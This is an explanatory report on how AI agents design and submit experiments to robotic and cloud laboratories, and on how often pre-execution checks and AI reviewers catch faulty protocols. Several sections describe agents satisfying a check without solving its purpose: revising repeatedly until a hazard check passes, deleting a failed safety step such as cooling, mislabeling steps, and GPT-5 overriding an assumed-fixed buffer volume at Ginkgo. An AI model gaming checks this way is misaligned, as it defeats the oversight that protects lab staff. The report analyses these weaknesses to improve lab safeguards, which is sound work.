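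IBM introduced RoboRXN in 2020. According to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*, a chemist only had to log on to a website and draw a molecule, and the software and the robot did the rest. ChemCrow took the place of the chemist at the website. When a user asked it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, it identified a suitable molecule, looked up its structure and called a tool named ReactionExecute, which did the following:

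1. It requested a synthesis plan from IBM's prediction software.
2. It obtained the plan as a list of actions for the robot.
3. It retrieved the platform's validation results for that list.
4. GPT-4 changed the actions in response to the errors and warnings, and the tool repeated the validation until the procedure was fully valid.
5. It asked the user for permission to launch the synthesis.

Bran and colleagues name two errors that the platform typically reports, "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action". ChemCrow responded to the first by increasing the amount of solvent. The researchers don't explain the rule behind this error, but in a preprint with the same title, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) list what went into the robot's 100-millilitre reactor in the final procedure for each compound, and the total is always at least 15 millilitres. The platform may have required a minimum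 volume so that the stirrer or the sampling needle could reach the liquid, in which case the error came from an executability check.

The faulty procedures came from IBM's prediction software, which translates a reaction into steps for the robot and sometimes produces steps that the robot can't perform. IBM's platform rejected these procedures, and GPT-4 repaired them. ChemCrow saved some labour, since a person normally had to make these repairs. But the case provides little evidence about how RoboRXN would handle a procedure that a language model wrote from scratch.

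The validation appears to be server-side, because ChemCrow obtained the results from IBM's platform. The ChemCrow paper does not report how many rounds of revision each compound needed, or whether the platform would have refused to launch a procedure that had failed validation. If the platform would have launched it anyway, the validation was only advisory, and ChemCrow's loop enforced it.

### Four compounds, and one made elsewhere

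RoboRXN made the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. The researchers identified each product by measuring the mass of its molecules. For DEET, they expected a value of 192 and found 192.14, and the others matched about as well.

This is good evidence that each compound was present in the mixture, but not of how much, and Bran and colleagues give no yields or purities for the four. A mass measurement also can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts each come in left- and right-handed forms, and chemists use them to control the handedness of other molecules, so a catalyst with the right mass could still be the wrong form.

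The preprint's ingredient list includes 0.4 millilitres of a 1 mole per litre catalyst solution and gives the amount of catalyst as 4 millimoles, ten times the correct figure of 0.4 millimoles. The entry for Takemoto's catalyst has the same error. The robot presumably worked from volumes, so the error probably affects only the written account. Software could easily catch it in a protocol that included volume, concentration and amount, much as Emerald checks whether the parts of a gradient add up to more than 100%.

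ChemCrow also helped design a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light. The researchers asked for one that absorbs at 369 nanometres, but the molecule absorbed most strongly at 336. Chemists seem to have made it by hand rather than on RoboRXN, since the preprint describes round-bottomed flasks and a purification column.

IBM allowed the ChemCrow team to use RoboRXN only for the syntheses they reported, and two of the six authors worked at IBM Research. The company therefore knew the customers and could consider the target molecules before the agent sent anything, which is an informal form of misuse screening. Bran and colleagues also acknowledge that a person with the same access could probably have achieved the same result by using the tools one at a time. The experiments show that GPT-4 could operate the system, but they did not test what would happen if a stranger's agent tried to.

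### The safety checks on ChemCrow's side

ChemCrow has its own safety tools, some of which run automatically when a user requests a synthesis. One compares the requested molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. The agent stops if the molecule is on a list and gives a warning if it closely resembles a listed one. Another tool checks whether a public database classifies the molecule as explosive. A third summarises the molecule's hazards for the user. Where the database has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its own knowledge but must disclose this.

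These checks run on the client side, so whoever operates the agent controls them. They screen for misuse and perform part of a hazard review, neither of which RoboRXN's reported error messages cover. But they examine molecules one at a time. Sodium carbonate and dilute hydrochloric acid would each pass both the weapons list and the explosives classification, even though mixing them in a capped vial would release carbon dioxide and build up pressure.

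ChemCrow's evaluation gives laboratories some reason for caution about adding a language model to judge whether a whole procedure is safe. Four chemists compared ChemCrow's answers on 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 without tools, and strongly preferred ChemCrow's. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. When Bran and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do the grading, it favoured its own answers, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete.

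Newer models are probably better judges of chemistry, so the result shouldn't count heavily against them, but it still suggests how an AI reviewer can fail. A reviewer that lacks the knowledge to write a correct procedure may also fail to recognise a wrong one, especially if it is well written. A laboratory that wants an AI reviewer should test it on procedures with known hazards, including some that are well written.

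### Revising until the check accepts

Bran and colleagues believe that ChemCrow's ability to adapt a procedure until it is valid helps to alleviate concerns about laboratory safety. This is reasonable, because most faults in a protocol are honest mistakes, and the quickest way to get a mistake corrected is to tell its author what it is. For example, a reactor with too little liquid may not stir properly, and adding solvent fully solves the problem. A human chemist would make the same change in response to the same message, but might not see it until the next morning. If the platform didn't report why it rejected a protocol, the agent would have to guess and might change something that was correct.

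Feedback also brings details of the laboratory's equipment into the protocol. Each rejection supplied a fact missing from GPT-4's training data, such as how much liquid RoboRXN's reactor needs or the names of the heater-shaker's methods.

The less flattering interpretation is that acceptance shows only that the final version satisfies the rules that the platform tests. Suppose a procedure dissolves two reagents in 5 millilitres of solvent and stirs them for an hour, and the platform rejects it because the reactor needs 15. The agent triples the solvent, and the procedure passes. But each reagent is now only a third as concentrated, so its molecules meet the other reagent's less often. For a simple reaction between the two, reaching the same degree of completion takes three times as long. The procedure still allows one hour. It has become valid and, at the same time, less likely to work. (It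 may also have become a little safer, since extra solvent absorbs heat.)

An agent can also satisfy a check by deleting the step that failed it. If it receives the complaint "invalid purify action", it can correct the purification or remove it, and either change may make the procedure valid. The preprint doesn't record how ChemCrow dealt with this complaint. The three catalyst procedures contain no purification of the product, only a filtered sample for analysis, but IBM's software may never have proposed a purification for them. Deleting a step matters more when the step is a safety measure. If a platform rejected a badly specified cooling step, the procedure might pass with no cooling.

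Repeated attempts make this worse. If a check catches 95% of the hazardous versions of a procedure, each one has a 5% chance of passing, and an agent that submits 20 different versions has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because successive drafts tend to resemble each other, and that could lower the figure. But the agent also revises using the error messages, which steer it towards whatever the check fails to cover. This can happen without bad intentions, because a model trying to get a procedure accepted will keep the versions that produce fewer errors.

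Which interpretation fits depends on how closely the rule matches its purpose. A rule about the minimum volume in a reactor matches its purpose almost exactly, so a procedure that satisfies it has solved the problem, and detailed feedback and unlimited attempts do little harm. A hazard rule is usually a rough substitute for a chemist's judgement. It might prohibit heating a particular solvent above a set temperature, and an agent can satisfy it by choosing an equally dangerous solvent that no rule covers.

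A laboratory can therefore treat the two kinds of rejection differently. If a protocol is rejected for a missing unit or a shortage of solvent, the laboratory can return it to the agent with a full explanation. If a protocol fails a hazard check, the laboratory can hold it and any later version from the same agent for human review, instead of treating the next draft as a new submission. This would delay some harmless corrections and take up reviewers' time, but probably much less time than reading every protocol.

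ChemCrow already asks the user's permission before launching a synthesis, so such a review could happen then. But it asks after the revisions, when the procedure has passed validation and the user has little reason to refuse. If the user saw the first and last drafts side by side, along with the platform's validation errors, they could tell whether the agent had added 10 millilitres of solvent or dropped the cooling step.

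## Longer automated campaigns at Strateos, Emerald Cloud Lab and Ginkgo Bioworks

Coscientist submitted one experiment to Emerald, and ChemCrow made four compounds on RoboRXN, so both teams would probably have missed a fault that appears in one run out of fifty. Two longer campaigns lasted about six months each. In one, a statistical program designed enzymes and Strateos's robots tested them. In the other, GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates of experiments for Ginkgo. There is less evidence from Emerald, because in the fullest account of sustained work there, researchers chose the experiments themselves.

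### An enzyme search at Strateos

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, a system that looks for heat-tolerant versions of enzymes without a person choosing the experiments. Its agent uses a Gaussian process rather than a language model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value for every untested candidate and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

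The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, prepared 34 pieces of DNA that can join in 1,352 ways, each encoding a different enzyme from a family that breaks down sugars. In each round the agent picked three combinations, the robots made and tested the enzymes, and the agent updated its predictions. Four identical agents worked separately for 20 rounds, for a total of 240 tests, not counting those of the six natural enzymes that every agent started from.

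To choose a candidate, the agent calculated a score:

score = P × (T − T_min + u)

T is the predicted heat tolerance, T_min is the lowest prediction for any candidate, u is the uncertainty and P is the probability that the enzyme works. Suppose one candidate's prediction is 8 °C above the lowest, with an uncertainty of 4 °C and a 90% chance of working. It scores 0.9 × (8 + 4) = 10.8. Another candidate's prediction is 10 °C above the lowest, with an uncertainty of 10 °C and a 50% chance of working. It scores 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10, so the agent would test the safer candidate first. Adding the uncertainty encourages the agent to explore, while multiplying by P keeps it from spending most of its budget on enzymes that don't work.

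A pre-execution check has few errors to catch with an agent like this. Every candidate is a valid combination of DNA that the laboratory already holds, and the same procedure tests them all, so the agent can't misspell an option or invent a step. Strateos's server could apparently refuse a faulty Autoprotocol document, but Rapp and colleagues don't report how many it refused. There may have been few refusals apart from those caused by stock shortages.

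### Keeping failed runs out of the model

The important checks took place during and after each run. The robots joined the pieces of DNA, copied the resulting gene many times, and added it to a cell extract that made the enzyme. They then heated portions of the enzyme to different temperatures and measured how much activity remained. At Strateos the procedure took about ten hours, split over two days.

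SAMPLE tested the work at three points:

1. A dye that glows in the presence of double-stranded DNA showed whether the joining and copying had worked.
2. Software tested whether the enzyme's reaction followed a normal course, and whether its activity fell along an S-shaped curve as the temperature rose.
3. The activity had to be higher than the small amount that the cell extract produces by itself.

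If a run failed any of these tests, SAMPLE marked it as inconclusive and put the enzyme back among the candidates. The software also checked each well using a fluorescent marker. If a well's signal was below 20% of the average, the software treated this as a pipetting failure and left that well out of the curve.

The hard part is that a dead enzyme and a botched run can look the same, since neither shows any activity. If the agent took every blank result as evidence of a dead enzyme, it would learn to avoid good designs. SAMPLE therefore required two such results before it recorded an enzyme as inactive. About 9% of the experiments failed, presumably because of errors in handling liquids. If a good enzyme had a 9% chance of looking dead in any one test, the chance of this happening twice in a row would be 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.8%. (This assumes that the failures are independent. A spoiled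 tube of DNA would fail every time.)

This required many repeated tests. Most of the inconclusive results came from enzymes that were in fact inactive and needed their second test. Each agent could run 60 tests, but the agents found their best enzymes after searching less than 2% of the combinations, which is at most 27 each. Repeats probably account for much of the difference.

Two false results still got through, each giving an inactive enzyme a value for heat tolerance. Rapp and colleagues noticed them but left them in to see whether the agents would recover, and both affected agents did. Agent 3 received its false result in round 5 and had found stable enzymes by round 7. Agent 1 received one in round 10 and took until round 17, but the false result may not have caused the delay, because the four agents' searches had already diverged. Small measurement errors on the six starting enzymes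 had led them to choose different candidates in the first round.

All four agents ended up in the same region of the search, with enzymes at least 12 °C more stable than the natural ones they started from. People then made the four best enzymes in bacteria and tested them by hand. All four were more stable than the best natural enzyme, two of them by nearly 10 °C, but the improvements were smaller than the robots had measured, which the researchers attribute to the different conditions. The manual test is valuable because it was the only one that did not depend on the robots' assay, and a flaw in that assay could have misled all four agents in the same way.

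The robots could have finished 20 rounds in one or two weeks if they had run continuously. The campaign took just under six months, including a pause of two and a half months caused by late shipments. Robot malfunctions, downtime and restocking also slowed it down. The researchers estimate that 20 rounds with one agent cost $5,200, of which $1,500, or $25 per test, went to Strateos.

### Function calls at Emerald, with people choosing

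Arias and Taylor's work at Emerald shows what a self-driving campaign would need, though in their account people still decide what to run next. They break the making and testing of their DNA structures into six function calls, which ship the DNA strands to Emerald, dissolve them, combine them, mix in the other ingredients, heat and cool the mixture while measuring it, and estimate the size of the resulting particles from how they scatter light. An agent could repeat the sequence with a different salt concentration each time.

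Some obstacles would hinder any agent. Emerald had no atomic force microscope, which the researchers' field uses to see whether a structure has the right shape, so Emerald had to ship samples that needed one back to the researchers, which slows the experimental loop. The temperature programs the researchers wanted also caused difficulties. Emerald changed some of its functions for them, but they expect a provider to be much less willing to make larger changes.

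Arias and Taylor distinguish users' programming mistakes, which the software generally reports, from faults inside the laboratory, which generally produce no error message and leave the customer with odd data. They suggest looking for clues to these faults in the pressure recorded during pipetting, photographs of the samples and the timeline of the run. An agent that looked only at the final number would mistake the effect of such a fault for a fact about DNA. SAMPLE's three tests deal with this problem for one procedure, but Emerald offers many, and someone would have to devise tests for each.

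Frisby, Gong and Langmead (2021), in *Asynchronous parallel Bayesian optimization for AI-driven cloud laboratories*, come closer to a closed loop. Their program, PROTOCOL, which resembles SAMPLE's agent, adjusted five instrument settings and the solvent ratio for liquid chromatography in a real cloud laboratory. The laboratory was probably Emerald, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Langmead lab introduces the first algorithm for AI-driven cloud labs* (2021) names as an example of a cloud laboratory.

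PROTOCOL is designed mainly to reduce the time lost to queues. A program that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment wastes days if every run has to wait for an instrument. PROTOCOL instead sends a batch of experiments, up to the number that the customer may run at once. Some experiments test settings close to the best so far, and others test regions with little data. In a simulation based on stored measurements, it easily beat ordinary methods. For the real laboratory, Frisby and colleagues claim only that it "makes progress toward the optimal setting".

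### GPT-5's 480 plates at Ginkgo

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, using an extract from broken-open bacteria, DNA and many chemicals. The recipe is hard to optimise because the ingredients affect one another. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 optimise the recipe to produce a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

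GPT-5 designed whole 384-well plates. A plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells, along with controls and samples of known concentration. Ginkgo's robots ran the plates and returned the results, and GPT-5 then designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results, only the model's general knowledge |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
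| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, more detailed data, the best published recipe, and better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring of the model's reasoning against a rubric that experts had written |

The plates add up to 480, as the paper says. The recipes add up to 28,008, but the paper gives 29,527 and doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates to the six rounds, whereas the joint paper gives those figures for the whole project. It isn't clear what the other 100 plates were for.

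The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published one. The comparison relies on the other laboratory's reported figures because the two recipes were not tested side by side. Performance jumped in round 3, but so many things changed at once that the model's share of the improvement can't be determined. All the researchers were current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work. Ginkgo Bioworks said at the time of the announcement that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

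### What the validation tested

Before a plate could run, its design had to pass a validator built with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The validator checked the plate's layout, its reserved columns, and the number and position of its controls. It also checked the number of repeats for each sample. For each list of reagents, it checked that the laboratory had them and that the volumes were within the allowed range. Other software then turned the approved design into instructions for the robots.

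These checks tested whether a design was in the right form and could be run. They were meant to stop the impractical designs that OpenAI calls "paper experiments". Neither company describes a hazard review of each design, and there was little need for one, because Ginkgo's staff had chosen the stock solutions and each reaction was only 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water.

Smith and colleagues do not say how many designs the validator rejected. They generated twice as many as they needed because some failed validation. If they always had enough valid designs, at most half failed. The actual share could be much smaller, because they also left valid designs unused.

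To help choose among the valid designs in the first three rounds, the researchers had another language model act as a senior scientist and criticise and score each one. In rounds 3 and 4 they used no scores, and costs continued to fall. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so it is unclear whether the AI critic's assessments were useful.

It is a little unclear how independent the validator was. From round 3, GPT-5 had access to a computer and the validation code. This let it use more detailed data and presumably also test its drafts before submitting them. Ginkgo's software probably validated the finished designs again before converting them, but the paper doesn't say so. If the software did check them again, letting the model read the rules was fairly harmless.

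### Two plates that passed and should not have

The researchers found two badly flawed plates after the robots had run them. Each well had a limit of 20 microlitres, and fixed ingredients took up 9, including 2 of a basic buffer, which left 11 for other reagents. In the first plate, GPT-5 tried to override the 2 microlitres of buffer so that it could add more of the other reagents without exceeding the limit.

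Suppose a design set the buffer to zero and used 13 microlitres of its own reagents. With the other 7 microlitres, the planned total would be 20. But a separate machine adds 2 microlitres of buffer to every well regardless of the design, so the well would hold 22. The team added a rule to prevent this from happening again.

GPT-5 kept the total within the limit but changed a number that the programmers had assumed was fixed. This caused no harm, but it shows that a validator that checks a sum is reliable only if the entries in it are correct. There is no reason to suspect bad intent, since a model trying to make more room in a well will naturally try whatever the rules allow.

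The second plate had a units error. GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, which turns 500 nanolitres into 0.0005 microlitres instead of 0.5. The wells contained only glucose and ribose, and made no protein. The robots could carry out this design, so an executability check would not have stopped it. A rule that every recipe must include the essential ingredients would have caught the error, though it might also have blocked a legitimate test of what happens without one of them.

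Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare, because only two of 480 plates (0.4%) were flawed. The laboratory therefore wasted very little, but the result is less informative about the validator or the model, because the 480 plates include only designs that had already passed validation. The published figures are consistent with a validator that rejected 200 faulty designs and missed two, catching 99%, or one that rejected eight and missed two, catching 80%. They also leave out any flaw too subtle for someone to notice in the results.

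### The people around the loop

Scientific American reports that Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, calls the system the "Waymo" of biology, after the driverless taxis, because researchers set the objective and the AI works out how to reach it. The comparison suits the design of the recipes better than the laboratory work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot procedures and the validator, grew the bacteria, made the extract and mixed the stock solutions. According to the paper, eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded materials and did the manual experiments, and another six monitored the laboratory remotely.

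They also fixed problems during the experiment. In round 0, identical wells on the same plate gave very different results, with a spread of more than 40% of the average in some cases. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. The staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical spread fell to 17%. No check of the protocol would have found this problem, because the recipes were valid and the fault was in the stock solutions.

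Ginkgo also took a fluorescence reading before each plate went into the incubator, to confirm that the cell extract and reference samples were present. The standard incubation was 20 hours, but plates sometimes stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. From round 3, the researchers gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times and records of liquid-handling errors. Before that, the model could not distinguish the effect of a recipe from the effect of a longer incubation.

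OpenAI acknowledges that improving the protocols and handling the reagents required human oversight, so the campaign isn't evidence of what would happen without it.

### How Ginkgo handles requests from outsiders

Ginkgo's public service, Ginkgo Cloud Lab, gives an outside agent much less freedom than GPT-5 had. It offers customers 14 services, most of which make a protein from the customer's sequence and measure it. Ginkgo publishes ordering instructions for AI agents. The agent requests the list of services, then sends an order with an email address, a service name and the protein sequences.

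Ginkgo Cloud Lab offers a fixed menu, like the stored protocols at Strateos, and the sequence is the main thing customers can choose. Its *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists the required fields and some limits. One service, at $39 per sample, tests whether the laboratory's cell extract can make a given protein. It accepts sequences of up to 1,800 DNA letters, and customers with longer ones are asked to get in touch. Most of the hazard in such an order depends on what the protein does, which can't be determined from the sequence's length or format.

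The reference describes no screening of the sequence. In its example, the server replies that the order has succeeded and returns a link to a payment page. Ginkgo may well screen orders later, before it makes any DNA, and its terms of service still apply, but "success" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has judged the protein safe. The payment page is a convenient place for human review, because if the operator keeps the card details from the agent, nothing gets made until a person has looked at the order and paid.

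For work that isn't on the menu, customers can use EstiMate, the AI program that assesses feasibility and gives a price. The service's website calls it a "pricing assistant", a more modest description than the one in Ginkgo Bioworks' launch announcement. Customers can also build a custom protocol from ready-made modules on another page.

The only outside account of EstiMate, Open Enzyme's working note *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* (2026), is limited. In it, a prospective customer describes giving the program a link to his project's website in May and receiving offers that included the $39 test. He advised treating the answer as "a quote-shaped marketing message until verified", which seems wise. An early answer from EstiMate is useful for ruling out impossible requests, but a language-based assessment of a loosely written plan is a weaker check than GPT-5's validator, which compared exact volumes with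 fixed limits. It is also unclear how often the laboratory later finds that EstiMate was wrong.

### Rejected and dangerous requests

In the last three rounds at Ginkgo, the robots ran 238 plates in about two months, or roughly four a day. At that rate, a person could glance at every design before it runs, and a plate of nothing but glucose and ribose would stand out. But a plate with 78 recipes of up to about 20 ingredients each can contain some 1,500 volumes, and someone checking them all could easily miss an error in one.

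Over six months, most of the reported trouble in these campaigns came from late deliveries, failed pipetting, solids in the stock solutions and busy incubators, all of which arise after a protocol has passed its checks. Better pre-execution checks could have prevented the two bad plates at Ginkgo, but probably very little of SAMPLE's 9%.

Neither Rapp and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues report how many requests the checks rejected, why, or how many attempts the agent needed before a design passed. Rejections should be easy to count, since a validator has to produce a result for every design. Researchers may leave the count out because a rejected design uses almost no resources and has no bearing on the enzyme or the recipe. But for anyone who wants to use such checks as a filter, it is one of the most useful numbers a campaign could produce.

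Neither campaign's agent is reported to have made a dangerous request, so even a full count would not show whether a laboratory would stop one. SAMPLE's agent could only rearrange 34 pieces of DNA for enzymes that digest sugar, and GPT-5 could only mix tiny amounts of reagents on Ginkgo's list. GPT-5 had to request anything new, and people decided what to buy.

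## Tests of how many errors pre-execution checks catch

The papers on SAMPLE and on GPT-5's work at Ginkgo don't report how many requests the checks rejected. A few research groups have tested such checks more directly, either by giving a checker protocols with known faults or by scoring an agent's protocols with and without a check. The detection rate is the share of faulty protocols that a check stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct protocols that it stops. Both are needed to judge a check, because one that rejects every protocol has a perfect detection rate.

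### AutoLabs and its two kinds of self-check

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for one model of robot, a liquid handler called Big Kahuna. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) ran each of 20 versions of the system ten times on each of five experiments, producing about 1,000 protocols. The versions differed in whether one language model did all the work or several agents shared it, and in their calculation tools, self-checks and models. They used GPT-4o, o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason through a problem before answering, or both. Newer models now outperform both.

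In a guided self-check, the system puts the finished protocol through seven reviews in a fixed order. Each review checks one thing, such as whether solids are given in milligrams and liquids in microlitres, whether the heating steps allow enough time, or whether the vials fit the chosen plate. The model corrects any errors it finds before the next review begins.

In an unguided self-check, o3-mini receives the protocol, the original instructions and the whole conversation with the user, along with an instruction to look for any mistake. It states whether the protocol needs changing, explains why and writes a corrected version. It can repeat this up to five times. Panapitiya told R&D World that the process can continue "until the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors".

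### What the self-checks fixed, and what they added

Panapitiya and colleagues scored each protocol against one that an expert had written. Their first score, F1, compares the list of steps and penalises both missing and extra ones. The second measures errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial:

nRMSE = √(average squared error) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

Suppose four vials should hold 0, 100, 200 and 300 microlitres of a solution, and the protocol puts 360 in the last one. The average squared error is 60² / 4 = 900, its square root is 30, and 30 / 300 gives a score of 0.1. Lower scores are better, and the best version of AutoLabs averaged about 0.03.

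Guided checks mainly improved the list of steps, while unguided checks mainly improved the amounts. With unguided checks, the error in amounts fell by 37% in the weakest single-agent version and by more than half in the others. These reductions seem to be relative to versions that had neither self-checks nor calculation tools, so the tools may account for part of the improvement. The choice of reviewer may also have contributed, because o3-mini did the unguided checking even when GPT-4o, a weaker model, had written the protocol. "Self-check" is therefore a slightly misleading name for those versions.

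The unguided checks also introduced faults. They split the addition of water into several steps, which often left the total correct but made the procedure longer, which lowered its score for steps. This did little harm in these experiments, but it would matter more in a procedure with concentrated acid, where the order of adding water affects safety.

The step score is a poor guide to safety. The expert's protocol for the simplest experiment has six steps. An AutoLabs protocol with all six and two unnecessary additions of water would score 0.86. One that left out a single step would score 0.91, even if that step were capping the vials before the robot shakes them.

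Panapitiya and colleagues describe four recurring kinds of mistake that the self-checks did not eliminate: extra solvent steps, inconsistent units, missing steps such as stirring or capping, and wrong volumes for diluted stocks. Missing steps were most likely when the request left out details. About half the protocols omitted cooling the plate to 25 °C after heating when the description didn't mention it, compared with almost none when it did.

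The study gives no detection rate because it scores finished protocols and doesn't count the faults that each check found or missed. Scoring finished protocols is a reasonable way to choose between versions of a system, but it can't show how much a laboratory should rely on the checks.

### Two runs on the robot, and an expert's oversights

The researchers also had an expert in the robot work with AutoLabs on all five experiments, answering its questions and correcting its mistakes. The protocols improved considerably, but the expert still missed some faults. In one experiment AutoLabs had omitted the stirring speeds, and in another it had assigned caps and stirring to the wrong plates. A single expert is weak evidence about experts in general, but the result suggests that people overlook routine settings when concentrating on the chemistry.

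The robot's own software accepted all five expert-guided protocols. The researchers then ran all five experiments successfully in a simulation mode, in which the software works through the procedure without moving the arms. If they simulated the same protocols, this is a small but informative test of an executability check, because the simulator passed at least two protocols with known faults. That is expected, since a robot can execute a protocol that leaves a vial unstirred.

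Only the two simplest experiments ran on the physical robot. One made eight samples of naphthalene in methanol to calibrate an instrument. The other made 24 battery electrolytes from three lithium salts, with small amounts of an additive. Panapitiya and colleagues call both runs successful, so the instructions worked on the machine. One of the salts, lithium hexafluorophosphate, can release toxic hydrogen fluoride on contact with moisture. None of the seven guided reviews covers this kind of hazard, so the chemists presumably dealt with it themselves.

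### Thirteen planted errors

The validator in *AEGIS*, the system that also watches pipette tips with a camera, was tested more directly. The researchers took 11 working protocols for the Opentrons OT-2 robot, mostly from the manufacturer's tutorials and library, and wrote 13 faulty ones, each with one planted error. In one, the robot used the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and for the control that should contain no DNA. Others left out an ingredient or ran a series of dilutions in the wrong direction.

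A language model read each protocol along with 22 written rules, such as "fresh tip between every PCR template and the NTC" (the no-DNA control), and reported which rules the protocol broke. The researchers tried five models, repeated the test without the rules, and tried a simple program that searched the code for suspicious patterns.

All five models caught all 13 planted errors, with or without the rules. They also flagged two of the tutorials, which contained a real fault in how they reused tips. The other nine protocols were correct, so any flag on them was a false alarm. With the rules, three models flagged one of the nine, another flagged two and the last flagged three. Without the rules, Claude Opus 4 flagged three, o4-mini flagged six and the other three models flagged eight each. Without the rules, those three models caught every planted error mainly because they flagged nearly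 every protocol.

The pattern-matching program missed five of the 15 faulty protocols and, judging by its published score, raised two false alarms. Catching four of the five would have required following the logic of the code, for example noticing that a loop reuses a tip because of a default setting. A simple program might find more of the faults in a format like Autoprotocol, which has no loops and lists every transfer.

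Catching all 13 errors does not rule out a catch rate well below 100%. A checker that catches only 80% of such errors would still catch 13 in a row about once in 18 attempts (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The researchers planted errors that their rules covered, one rule per protocol, and they describe the result as a test of those rules rather than of errors in general. People wrote the protocols and chose the errors, so an agent's mistakes may be different.

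The models also relied partly on variable names and comments in the code to identify each type of experiment. An agent that labelled its steps wrongly, by accident or to get a protocol accepted, could mislead a checker that relies on those labels, but *AEGIS* did not test this.

A laboratory can ask whether a protocol is correctly written, executable, harmless and permitted, but the planted errors fall outside these four questions. A shared pipette tip, for example, meets all four conditions but can ruin the measurement. The test therefore covers experimental design, which Arias and Taylor found Emerald's software mostly leaves to the user. The results suggest that a provider could add such a check fairly cheaply, since an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, matched the best commercial models and took about a minute per protocol.

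### How false alarms add up

The *PhysDox* benchmark (2026) tests whether language models can judge if a protocol is physically feasible. Its protocols come from another field, physiological sensing, which uses instruments to record signals from the body. Four model variants wrongly flagged an average of 20.85% of the valid protocols. Giving the models tools reduced this to 14.44%. The models also missed some violations serious enough to make a protocol unusable, so making them flag fewer protocols would not solve the problem.

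None of these tests involved chemistry, and the rates would differ for chromatography or synthesis. But false alarms could still outnumber real ones, as they would in misuse screening. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 protocols, 50 of them faulty, and its checker catches all 50. If the checker also flags more than 50 of the 950 sound protocols, most of its alarms are false.

| False-alarm rate | Correct protocols flagged, out of 950 | Share of all alarms that are real |
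|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9, the best result in *AEGIS* | 106 | 32% |
| 14.44%, *PhysDox* with tools | 137 | 27% |
| 20.85%, the *PhysDox* average | 198 | 20% |
| 8 in 9, three models without rules in *AEGIS* | 844 | 6% |

Even at the lowest rate, two alarms in three are false. The check is still useful for deciding what to review, because reading 156 flagged protocols is much less work than reading 1,000. It would work less well as an automatic barrier.

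An agent may also respond to a false alarm by changing something that was correct. In a mild example, AutoLabs' reviewing model objected to an acceptable procedure and made it worse by adding extra water steps. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a "protocol firewall" designed to limit such damage. One agent finds a suspicious passage and proposes the smallest repair it can, and the system then compares the repaired version with the original to see whether anything else has changed. If the repair fails, both versions go back to the agent with an explanation. This would help with the danger raised by ChemCrow's method, that an agent might satisfy a check by deleting a cooling step, but only if the original protocol included that step.

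### Checking one's own work

A model that reviews its own protocol can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. AutoLabs' electrolyte experiment shows how. The chemist wanted vials of 500 microlitres containing up to 1% ethylene carbonate, and the laboratory had the ethylene carbonate only as a 1% solution. For a vial that should contain 0.4%, the correct calculation is:

500 × 0.004 = 2 microlitres of ethylene carbonate

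2 / 0.01 = 200 microlitres of the 1% solution

GPT-4o tended to treat the solution as pure ethylene carbonate, which would mean adding 2 microlitres, a hundredth of the right amount. If the same model checks its arithmetic using the same assumption, it will miss the error. The reasoning models usually interpreted the request correctly, which may be why the unguided check, with o3-mini as reviewer, improved the amounts so much.

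As an invented example, suppose an agent writes 100 faulty protocols, half because of careless slips and half because it misread the request. A self-check that finds 80% of the slips but misses every misreading would catch 40. A separate reviewer that finds 80% of both kinds would catch 80. The real gap is probably smaller, because a model sometimes catches its own misreading on a second look, and two different models often misread a request the same way.

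A separate program can also give a wrong result if the agent enters the wrong input. One of AutoLabs' calculation tools works out the concentration of a solution from its name. In one experiment the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the tool returned a concentration for the wrong liquid.

A check on the laboratory's server has a different limitation, because it usually lacks information about what the customer wanted. Two microlitres of the ethylene carbonate solution is a reasonable request if the customer wants that little. AutoLabs' unguided check could in principle catch the mistake because it had the whole conversation, including the percentages the chemist had asked for. The server does have other reliable information, such as what is in the tube and what the instrument can do. GPT-5's designs at Ginkgo went through a server-side validator, which passed a plate containing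 only glucose and ribose.

It therefore makes sense for both the agent and the laboratory to check the protocol. The agent can compare it with the request, preferably using a different model without access to the reasoning that produced the protocol. The laboratory can check it against the stock, the instruments and any hazard rules, and only this check counts as a safety barrier.

### Simulating the workbench

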